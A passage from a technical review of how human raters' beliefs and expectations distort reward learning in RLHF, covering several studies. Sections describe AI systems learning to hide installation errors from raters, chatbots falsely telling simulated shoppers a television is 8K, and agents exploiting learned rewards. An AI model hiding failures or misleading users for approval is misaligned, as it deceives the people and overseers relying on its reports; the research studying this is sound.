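| Partial return, either rater | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken rater | 0 | −3 | 3 |
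| Cumulative advantage, informed rater | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, mistaken rater | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Bootstrapped return, informed rater | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Under partial return, both raters would favour A, because one step carries a smaller penalty than two. Partial return therefore can't explain why someone who wants the treasure quickly would favour B. The other two formulas give the same probabilities here because both clips start in the same cell. Under either, the mistaken rater picks A 95% of the time and the informed rater picks B 88% of the time.

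The formulas lead to different conclusions about what the mistaken rater wants. An algorithm that assumes partial return can explain a lead of 3 only by the steps in the clips, so it assigns the step to the left a reward it doesn't have. If an algorithm assumes cumulative advantage and its model of the row doesn't wrap around, it also assumes that the rater knows the row doesn't wrap around, so it infers that there is something valuable at the left-hand end. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can instead infer that the rater merely expects good things to follow from cell 1.

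### Clips that end in the same state

A single comparison can't show whether that last explanation is right. The algorithm also needs comparisons between clips that end in the same state, because the rater's expectations then cancel:

$$\Big[\sum r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)\Big]-\Big[\sum r(s'_t,a'_t)+V(s_T)\Big]=\sum r(s_t,a_t)-\sum r(s'_t,a'_t)$$

Suppose the mistaken rater compares the single step from cell 2 to cell 1 with a clip in which the robot first goes right to cell 3 and then returns through cell 2 to cell 1. The scores are −1 + 9 and −3 + 9, so the direct route leads by 2, whatever the rater thinks of cell 1. The algorithm learns that each wasted step lowers the score by 1. It can then attribute 1 of clip A's lead of 3 over clip B to B's extra step, and the other 2 to the rater expecting more from cell 1 than from cell 4. A robot that has the real layout can then go right to reach the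 treasure.

The same method would distinguish the two raters who gave identical labels when comparing rest with exercise. Suppose they compare two complete stories instead of two pieces of advice. In one, a patient rests and recovers, and in the other, a patient exercises and recovers. Recovery is worth 1 in both, so the stories differ in value only by the discomfort of exercise. Rater 1, who puts that discomfort at 0.2, favours the first story 55% of the time, and rater 2, who puts it at 0.7, favours it 67% of the time. A developer who knew the true recovery rates could combine them with these answers to work out that rater 1 would choose exercise if they knew the rates too.

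The two end states must be the same in every respect that the rater thinks will matter later. If rater 1 believes that exercise also prevents relapses, "the patient recovers" describes a different state in each story, and the rater's belief about the future affects the choice again.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, comparisons between clips can reveal a person's goals in general. The first axiom concerns how events unfold over an endless future, which is what the person ultimately cares about. It requires that the person rank all such futures, and gambles between them, by expected reward under some reward function $r$, always preferring more. This excludes someone who cares about the order of events or who judges a whole history by its best moment.

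The second axiom connects those ultimate preferences to the choice between clips. Under this axiom, the person imagines how events will continue by assuming a policy for the AI and a set of dynamics for the world. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The imagined future may be quite wrong, but the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on which clip came first.

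By the theorem, there is then a pair $(r,V)$ whose bootstrapped return explains all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, $r$ correctly represents what the person ultimately wants.

To prove the first claim, Marklund and Van Roy measure each reward relative to the long-run average, which keeps the totals finite. The second axiom makes this average the same for every clip. The total for an imagined future is then the relative reward inside the clip plus the relative reward expected afterwards. The latter depends only on the clip's last state, so it can serve as $V$.

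The second claim requires a proof that no other reward function would fit. The proof uses only clips that end in one particular state, so that $V$ cancels. Comparisons of one-step clips then rank every combination of state and action from worst to best. To measure a combination in between, the proof compares a long clip that repeats it with an equally long clip that mixes the best and worst combinations. If the person is indifferent when the best one makes up 30% of the mixture, the combination being measured is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The proportions of time serve the same purpose as probabilities do when economists measure utility with gambles. No step depends on whether the imagined future is realistic.

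The theorem lets us recover the person's goals but not necessarily their beliefs. The mistaken rater may have given cell 1 a value of 9 because they thought the row wraps around, or because they thought the robot can jump. Both beliefs produce the same $V$. This hardly matters for training a robot, because the robot can use its own knowledge of the world, but a researcher who wanted to correct the rater would still have to ask what they believed.

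A more serious restriction is that Marklund and Van Roy define reward in terms of states the rater observes, and don't consider raters who misread what the AI did. They also treat beliefs as fixed. The mistaken rater should learn that the row doesn't wrap around from a clip in which the robot bumps into the left-hand wall and stays put, but in the model the rater learns nothing from it. Finally, the proof uses choices between all possible sequences of states and actions, including ones the real environment could never produce.

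### Two simulated raters with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy used a simulation to test how many comparisons the method would need in practice. They simulated two raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 everywhere else. Both raters expected the robot to get closer to the corner on 90% of its steps and to stay put on the rest. One rater also thought the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side, and therefore placed a high value on the other corners.

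Each rater compared three-step random walks and chose by the logit rule. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed every pair of walks that ended in the same cell. The algorithm still recovered the same reward function from both raters, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 for each of the 25 cells, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Learning was slow partly because the rater's expectations can outweigh the rewards. When two clips are otherwise equal, adding 1 to the reward of the first raises the chance that the rater chooses it from 50% to 73%. If expectations already put that clip ahead by 5, the same increase only raises the chance from 99.3% to 99.8%, which is hard to detect. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first rater's expectations by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed considerably. Making all the clips end in the same cell sped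 it up, especially when the expectations were large.

The simulated raters chose by exactly the formula that the algorithm assumed, so the simulation says nothing about whether real raters do so.

### If raters use another formula

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out whether an algorithm that assumes the wrong formula recovers the rater's goals, given unlimited data and knowledge of the real dynamics. The table shows their results.

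| What the rater judges | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

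Bootstrapped return is a safe assumption for raters who look only at the rewards shown, since it includes them as the special case in which $V$ is zero everywhere. Assuming partial return is unsafe if raters also consider the value of the state a clip ends in. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state the rater values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The rater will tend to choose the first clip. If such pairs are common in the data, an algorithm based on partial return will assign the first action the higher reward. This can happen even if the rater's expectations are accurate.

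The middle row of the table is the worrying one, because a rater who judges decisions looks at what an action should have led to and may ignore what actually happened. Suppose a clip shows the robot in cell 1 pushing against the left-hand wall. A rater who believes the row wraps around, and who judges by cumulative advantage, will think this is the best possible move. All three algorithms would then produce a robot that keeps pushing against the wall. The bootstrapped return therefore separates goals from beliefs only if raters judge the results they see.

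### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues collected human data on this question with a game about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50 and hitting a sheep cost \$50, and either one ended the game. Each move cost \$1, or \$2 on brick. Some cells had a coin, which earned \$1, or a roadblock, which cost \$1. Participants learned the rules by playing and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers knew the reward function because they had told participants to maximise the van's earnings.

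They recruited 143 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for choosing a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons.

The regret formula predicted these choices better than partial return did. Its average log loss on held-out data was 0.573, against 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for guessing. This means the regret formula gave the participants' actual answers a typical probability of about 56%, and partial return about 54%. Neither formula explains most of what people did. But among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more (p < 0.0001), so they were judging more than the rewards in the clip.

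A more flexible formula, which gave separate weights to the value of the first state, the rewards in the clip and the value of the last state, reduced the loss to 0.548. The fitted weights can be compared with the ones each theory requires:

| | Value of first state | Rewards in clip | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
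| Fitted to participants | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the last state nearly as much weight as regret and bootstrapped return both require. The weight they gave the first state was about halfway between what regret requires and what bootstrapped return requires, which suggests that they gave the van some credit for escaping a bad position.

The study has two important gaps when it comes to separating beliefs from values. Actions in the delivery game had no random effects, so a good decision always led to a good outcome. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that regret is then the same as a score based on outcomes. The data therefore can't show whether people were judging decisions or results, and the middle row of the robustness table depends on that distinction. Participants had also learned how the game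 worked, and Knox and colleagues calculated the values of the states from its real rules. The study shows that people look ahead, but it doesn't test what happens when they do so with false beliefs.

The choice of formula also affected the rewards that Knox and colleagues learned from the data. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always did. But partial return reached that level only after Knox and colleagues collected a second round of comparisons specifically to improve its results. With the first round alone, it had always produced driving worse than random moves.

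Part of the problem was that the clips in the first round nearly always contained the same number of moves. Adding a constant to the reward for every move then changes both scores equally and leaves the choices unchanged. But in a game that can end early, the constant can change the best strategy. If the algorithm learns that each move earns \$1 instead of costing \$1, the best strategy may be to avoid the destination forever. Clips of different lengths can reveal the cost of a move, as the wasted steps did in the treasure example.

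The formula people follow isn't fixed, either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence it in three ways. Showing people each clip's regret or partial return brought their choices close to the chosen formula, as did training them to use it. The first method is only a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the reward function. Training worked less well when people applied it to a new game, where one of the formulas had no detectable influence on their choices. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some formulas in some settings. These findings suggest that a developer could ask raters to judge the results in a clip rather than the decisions, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the bootstrapped return to future work.

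### A single comparison of two answers

Most raters who label chatbot answers don't compare clips of several steps. They see a prompt and two answers, and each answer amounts to a clip with one action. Its bootstrapped return is

$$r(\text{prompt},\text{answer})+V(\text{prompt followed by answer})$$

Here $r$ is whatever the rater values in the answer itself, and $V$ is what they expect to come of it. The state is the text so far, so two different answers never end in the same state and the expectations never cancel. We can therefore add any amount to an answer's $r$ and subtract it from its $V$ without changing any choice.

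The two raters who compared rest with exercise are an example of this, if we count the discomfort of following the advice as part of $r$ and the expected recovery as $V$. For exercise, rater 1 has an $r$ of −0.2 and a $V$ of 0.5, while rater 2 has an $r$ of −0.7 and a $V$ of 0.7. Both score exercise 0.4 below rest. More raters, more prompts or a better algorithm would not separate the two terms without a further assumption, such as that the rater's expectations depend only on an answer's medical content and $r$ only on its tone. The conclusion would then depend on whether that assumption is true.

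Longer conversations don't automatically help, because two different transcripts also count as different states. To use the method of shared end states, a researcher would have to define the end state as something outside the text, such as whether a patient recovered, and show it to the rater.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the usual algorithm, which assumes partial return, recovers $V$ plus a constant from one-step comparisons. $V$ is the reward in a state plus all the reward the rater expects afterwards, and the algorithm treats the whole sum as reward. The proof assumes that each comparison is between two steps from the same state, and that the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through others. With longer clips, the algorithm learns some mixture of reward and $V$.

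If the AI gives one answer and the task ends there, this does no harm as long as the rater's expectations are correct, because the AI should choose the answer with the best total, and the reward model has learned that total. The rater's false beliefs do cause harm, because they are part of the total too.

When the AI acts repeatedly, treating expected reward as reward can do harm even if every belief is correct. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example, which the following numbers illustrate. An AI starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of success. When it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone with a reward of -1. From there it can go to a goal with a reward of 20 before returning to the ordinary state. This loop gives an average reward of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the stepping stone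 a reward of 1, because raters are pleased to see the AI get there. Under the reward model, the loop averages about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives 1 per step. The AI therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is -1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons of therapists' transcripts. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer. Therapists would rightly favour transcripts in which a patient manages the first minute. But because a cured patient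 would stop coming, an AI that valued this success as an end in itself might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

These examples show that the mixture can be harmful, but they don't show how often it is. The three-state theorem assumes that the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to stay on. Many chatbot tasks don't have this structure, although tasks for long-running assistants could.

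### Beliefs about what the AI can do

All three formulas leave open whose behaviour the rater is imagining. Regret, as Knox and colleagues define it, compares each action with the best possible one and assumes that the best possible behaviour will follow. Dandekar and colleagues replace this with the behaviour the rater expects from the AI after training. If $\pi_b$ is that expected policy, the score becomes

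$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi_b}(s_t)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

In a stripped-down version of their example of the car on the cliff road, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky action leads to a point where the AI will either win or lose the same amount. The risky action is worth taking only if the AI wins more than half the time. Suppose the stake is 1 and a rater expects the AI to lose 30% of the time, but it will lose 60%. The rater values the risky action at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but its true value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The rater's labels will train the AI to take a risk it isn't good enough to take.

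A rater's beliefs about the car's ability can affect their choice even when both clips end in the same state. Suppose both clips follow the car to the same destination. Under the bootstrapped return, the rater's beliefs cancel, so only the time taken should matter. But a rater who doubts the car's steering could still sensibly choose the longer route, because choosing the shorter route along the cliff would train the car to take it again, and the car might not repeat its one success.

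The best beliefs for a rater to hold, according to Dandekar and colleagues, are accurate ones about how well the AI can perform after training on a given set of comparisons. Assuming perfect performance is right only if the AI could achieve it with enough good labels. They also prove a limit on how much a mistake can cost. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained AI's expected total reward falls by at most

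$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is ten times the size of the mistake, and with 0.99 it is a hundred times. The proof assumes one-step clips, labels without random errors, and an AI that learns each state separately and follows every label. The limit can be far above the actual loss. In the example of the risky action, $\delta$ is 0.6 and the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 is 6, but the AI loses only 0.2 by taking the risk.

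When the rater makes several mistakes, Dandekar and colleagues use the same limit with the largest $\delta$. This limit is too low if the rater overrates one action and underrates its alternative in the same state, because the two mistakes add up and the worst possible loss is twice as large.

To study an AI that really is limited, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that sometimes moved at random on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. The simulated raters had either a correct or an incorrect belief about how often it moved at random. The agent learned from their comparisons of 100 random paths, and the table gives its average total reward afterwards.

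| Rate of random moves the rater believed in | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was an actual rate of 10%, where raters who thought the agent was flawless did better than raters who knew the truth. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who believed the rate was 10% got a worse result than raters who believed it was zero, even though 10% is closer to the truth. At a rate of 30%, a correct belief had only a small advantage, and the margins of error for the two best results overlap. The simulation supports the idea that overconfident raters can lead a clumsy agent to the edge of a cliff,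 but it doesn't show that every improvement in a rater's beliefs will improve the agent.

Real people's labels also seemed to depend on such beliefs in Dandekar and colleagues' experiment with videos of a self-driving car, described earlier. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks. Those who had seen the crashes were more cautious than those who had seen good driving, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious in about 65% of pairs, counting ties as half.

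Dandekar and colleagues kept only the most confident answers to remove careless ones. But the videos may also have changed which answers people felt sure about, which could create or hide part of the difference. The experiment also doesn't show which doubt the crash video raised. In one pair, for example, the car either overtook a slow driver or stayed behind, so the clips ended in different places. A cautious participant might have doubted that the car could repeat the manoeuvre, or worried about what it would do next. Clips that ended in the same place would help to distinguish these doubts, because only the first should then affect the choice.

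Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI's known limitations and showing them recordings of its current behaviour during training. They warn that the recordings must be representative, because a developer could select ones that push labels in a desired direction. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach produces a better AI in a full training run with human raters. Raters would also still have to guess how much the AI will improve after the recordings, because their labels are supposed to depend on its later performance.

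## When raters misjudge what a model did or what its advice will cause

Comparing clips can separate goals from expectations only if raters see correctly what happened in each clip. The people who rated OpenAI's simulated robot hand thought it was grasping a ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball. Raters kept comparing new clips as the robot's behaviour changed, and the algorithm refitted its reward function to their answers, so their mistaken approvals trained the robot to repeat the pose. Improving the raters' view, as OpenAI did, works only when a bad view is the problem and the developer knows about it.

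### Crediting the behaviour the rater believed in

Lang and Forré leave the rater's mistake in place and change how the developer reads the feedback. They describe anything the AI does by a list of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball and how jerkily it moves. Each feature $i$ has three numbers. The behaviour really contains an amount $\lambda_i$ of it, the rater believes it contains $\epsilon_i$, and the rater values each unit at $R_i$. The true value of the behaviour and the score the rater gives it are then

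$$G=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{rater}}=\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

Both sums use the same $R_i$, because a rater who mistakes hovering for grasping still values grasping just as much. A developer who knows what the rater believed can try to solve the second equation for $R_i$ and substitute the result into the first.

In an invented example, a rater scores four clips. The three numbers in brackets stand for grasping, hovering in front of the ball, and jerkiness.

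| Clip | True features | Believed features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smooth grasp | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 2. Jerky grasp | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| 3. Hovering, filmed from the front | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 4. Hovering, filmed from the side | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

If the developer has only the first three clips, an ordinary reward model is fitted as if the raters had scored what really happened. It therefore assigns 5 to grasping, −2 to jerkiness and 5 to hovering. Hovering is easier than grasping, so a robot trained on these values would probably hover.

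A developer who uses the believed features also gets 5 for grasping and −2 for jerkiness, but cannot estimate a value for hovering. The rater thought the third clip showed another smooth grasp, so its score adds no information beyond the first clip's. Crediting the approval to grasping removes the false evidence that hovering is good, but a reward of 8 for hovering would still fit all three scores. In the fourth clip, filmed from the side, the rater can see that the hand is empty, and the score of 0 shows that hovering is worth nothing.

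### When the feedback pins down every value

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if knowing it lets the developer determine from the feedback the true value of anything the AI could do. They prove that a belief model is complete whenever the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater believed to be correct on some occasion. Adding up the rater's scores with the same weights then gives the behaviour's true value.

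For example, we can calculate the value of a hand that hovers jerkily, even though no clip in the table shows one. Its features, (0, 1, 1), equal the believed features of clip 4 plus those of clip 2 minus those of clip 1, so its value must be 0 + 3 − 5 = −2. Without clip 4, no weighted sum of believed features would give those of a hovering hand, because the rater would never have believed they had seen one.

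The rater can therefore be wrong about many clips, as long as they sometimes believe, even mistakenly, that they see each feature that matters. If the rater mistook a real grasp for hovering and gave it 0, a developer who knew about the mistake would learn how much the rater values hovering.

Lang and Forré give a similar example about computer code. A reviewer scores four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. A reward function that gives extra reward for vulnerabilities then fits the scores as well as the reviewer's real values do. If the reviewer scores a fifth piece and spots the vulnerability in it, the ambiguity disappears, even though the earlier oversight is still in the data. Some algorithms give unknown features a value of zero. That would have been right for hovering, but it would give a coding system no reason to avoid vulnerabilities.

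Prior knowledge can replace an observation. In another of their examples, a girl named Alice cares about four features of stories. From her scores for four stories, a researcher can work out that she likes non-linear plots (2) and scariness (1) and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). If the researcher already knows that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness, three stories are enough, and none has to be scary.

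The calculation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that values add up, so that a vulnerability is equally bad in a toy program and in a bank's software. It also uses exact numerical scores, whereas most raters only pick the better of two options. Above all, it requires the column of believed features, so it is useful only if it is easier to find out what raters believe than what they want. For example, a model with a single feature called "goodness" would satisfy the equations, but a developer who knew how much goodness each behaviour really had would already know the rater's values.

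### Belief models that are only good enough

Nobody has a full list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré drop the requirement that a developer know the rater's real belief model. The developer can instead use a model that covers it, meaning one that can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the real model can. If the covering model is complete, any values in it that reproduce the feedback also give the right value for every behaviour. However, a covering model may leave more ambiguity than the real one.

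They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid. The rater watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower. The rater cares only about whether the hand presses the button, not which way round the scene is. A model that treats all 16 arrangements as separate features covers the rater's model but isn't complete. It could assign a reward of 1 to pressing in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image, and the two would cancel in everything the rater sees. Requiring mirror images to have equal value removes this ambiguity.

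For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from large AI models. The internal activity of a very capable model would stand in for the true features, and that of a second version, adjusted to share the rater's blind spots, would stand in for the believed ones. Developers would use the rater's feedback to fit a linear scoring rule to the second model's activity, then apply the same rule to the first model's activity.

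Lang and Forré propose three ways to make the second version. Developers could show the model only what the rater saw, instruct it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable copy from the same training run. The first suits cases where the rater lacked information. The other two are more speculative, because a model told to think like a person may change its answers without changing its internal activity, and a weaker model may miss different things than a person would. Lang and Forré did not test any of the three. Asking raters what they think they saw, as economists ask people for their expectations, would measure beliefs more directly, at least for features that raters can name.

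### How ordinary training can reward concealment

The theory grew out of *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which represented a rater's belief as a set of probabilities over everything the AI might have done. Lang and Forré later judged this unrealistic because nobody thinks in such detail. The earlier paper also worked out what happens if developers ignore the rater's beliefs and use ordinary RLHF.

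In one of its examples, an AI installs software and a rater reads the log. The AI can skip a difficult installation, attempt it openly, or attempt it with a setting that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the AI skipped it or hid a failure.

In an invented example of this effect, an AI's attempt at a job succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the job is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, the rater suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes that the AI skipped the job.

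| What the AI does | True average value | Value to a rater with 20% suspicion | Value to a rater with 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Tries openly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

When raters are trusting, hiding errors looks like the best policy, so training will teach the model to hide them. With these numbers, being open about errors looks better only when the rater's suspicion is above 60%. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, and the AI's behaviour switched exactly where their formula predicted.

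Raters can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the AI turns on detailed logging, and the rater dislikes reading logs. A rater who takes the missing message as a sign that the AI did nothing will teach it to produce long logs, even though a successful installation without them would be better.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever ordinary RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, if the truly best policy doesn't also look best to the rater. The proof assumes unlimited data and that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, without chance. It starts from the fact that, for any policy,

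$$\text{apparent value}-\text{true value}=\text{average overestimate}-\text{average underestimate}$$

The chosen policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. This means raters either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater, and the proof doesn't require the AI to intend anything.

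Lang and colleagues also tested whether a correct model of the rater's beliefs would help. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used the correct belief model found it in three. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same with or without the hiding setting, so the feedback reveals only an average value for the two, and a reward function that favours hiding can still fit the feedback. The theory predicted the same kind of ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck.

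A more encouraging theorem shows that without such ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny error about someone's beliefs can ruin the inference, because their examples depend on rewards that the person's behaviour can't reveal, and the theorem assumes there are none. However, the theorem's bound can be loose, because it grows when the feedback barely distinguishes some values from others.

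The analysis holds the rater's beliefs fixed during training. A rater who notices that silent logs often precede broken software should become more suspicious, which would make hiding errors less rewarding. For a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how the AI behaves, apparent and true value are equal on average, even if the rater sees nothing. Real raters are far from that, but training them on the AI's known tricks would help.

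### Rating advice before and after the result

In these examples, the rater misses something that has already happened. The consequences of advice come later, so a better view of the conversation may not help the rater judge it. Liang and colleagues studied this problem in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In every conversation, a customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot's information listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified, but the customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

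Because the researchers had set the requirement and knew the features, they could calculate what Liang and colleagues call true utility:

- A customer who buys nothing gets 0.
- A customer who buys something that fails the requirement gets −1.
- A customer who buys something suitable gets the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid.

If the suitable televisions cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, for instance, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

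A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the training labels. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy, and said which service it found more satisfactory. For each of the three settings, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons and used 10,000 of them to train small chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In one condition, the simulated customer judged the service straight after the conversation. In the other, which they call hindsight simulation, the customer judged it after learning the outcome of the purchase, which a language model had simulated. In the main version, called partial hindsight, customers learned only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item they had bought met their requirement.

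Satisfaction rose steadily during training with immediate feedback, while true utility fell sharply and ended below zero. Both rose with hindsight feedback. The table shows the results for shopping with Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, and PPO trains it against a separate reward model.

| Training method | When the simulated customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
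|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction of 0.97 is almost 5 out of 5. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought something without the feature they had said they needed. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with immediate feedback had no information about the cheapest television's resolution but told the customer that it was 8K, and the customer bought it. The version trained with hindsight recommended the cheaper of the two sets that had 8K.

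The customer wanted the same television in both conditions, so the labels differed because the customer's beliefs about it differed. Immediate feedback rewarded the chatbot for creating a false belief. PPO, which lets the chatbot try out new answers during training, produced a worse result than DPO. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

Even after hindsight training, utility was only 0.18, a little better than the score of 0 for buying nothing. Training on immediate feedback also hurt performance outside shopping. On questions from HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after immediate-feedback training, compared with 58% after hindsight training. Some other tests showed much smaller differences.

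### What people thought of the two chatbots

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop using one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. The researchers told participants which feature they needed. Participants chose questions from a short menu, received prewritten replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service twice, and buyers learned between the two ratings whether their item had that feature. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

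| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that, before the outcome, people rated a chatbot that often misled them as highly as one that usually helped. A developer relying on ratings collected at that point would have had almost no reason to choose the better chatbot. Among people who used the misleading chatbot, the first rating had no significant relation to true utility (p = 0.47).

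The differences in the other rows are large, and all were statistically significant. But they come from only ten shopping scenarios, and everyone who used the same chatbot in the same scenario drew on the same prepared replies. Participants also weren't spending their own money. They had been told what to want, which makes true utility easy to calculate but leaves out real shoppers who care about several things at once and may change their minds.

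Liang and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on people's feedback. To show that the simulated customer was a good substitute, they asked 30 people in each of ten further scenarios which of two shops they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority all ten times, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. If the true rate of agreement were only 74%, the simulated customer would still match the majority in all ten about one time in twenty. Majority votes also hide disagreements between people, which would appear in a real set of labels.

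### When the simulator is wrong too

Real outcomes can take years, and it would be unethical to let people suffer the consequences of bad advice just to collect their ratings, so hindsight training depends on simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator don't create the same problem as errors in the rater's forecast. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

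$$\text{foresight}=\sum_s b(s\mid c)\,U(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{hindsight}=\sum_s w(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, $a$ is what the customer does after the conversation $c$, and $U$ is the resulting utility. The customer's belief $b$ depends on the conversation, so a chatbot can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic. The simulator's probabilities $w$ don't depend on the conversation, as long as developers keep it out of the simulator's instructions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort these probabilities.

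This conclusion is right, but the errors can still do harm. The advice can change $a$ even though it can't change $w$, so training will favour advice that leads people to do whatever the simulator is too optimistic about.

Showing a rater simulated outcomes does not correct a false belief if the simulator contains the same error. In the comparison of rest with exercise, rater 1 wrongly believed that rest works better. If the simulator uses the same false recovery rates, rater 1 will still favour rest by 0.4 on average, as they did before seeing any outcomes. With the true rates, they would have favoured exercise on average.

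The faulty simulator could even make good labels worse. A rater with the same tastes who knew the true rates would have favoured exercise without any simulation, but would favour rest after watching the simulated patients, because the simulation would have replaced their correct forecast with a wrong one.

Liang and colleagues also tested a less accurate simulator. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model, true utility after PPO training was 0.12 rather than 0.18, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This suggests that the method can tolerate some inaccuracy, but the experiment didn't test a misconception shared by the simulator and the raters. In the shopping task, the simulator only had to correctly apply a table of product features that determined whether a purchase was suitable. No such table exists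 for back pain, and a simulator that learned about medicine from the same kinds of text as the public may well have absorbed the same myths, just as a reward model may absorb them from raters.

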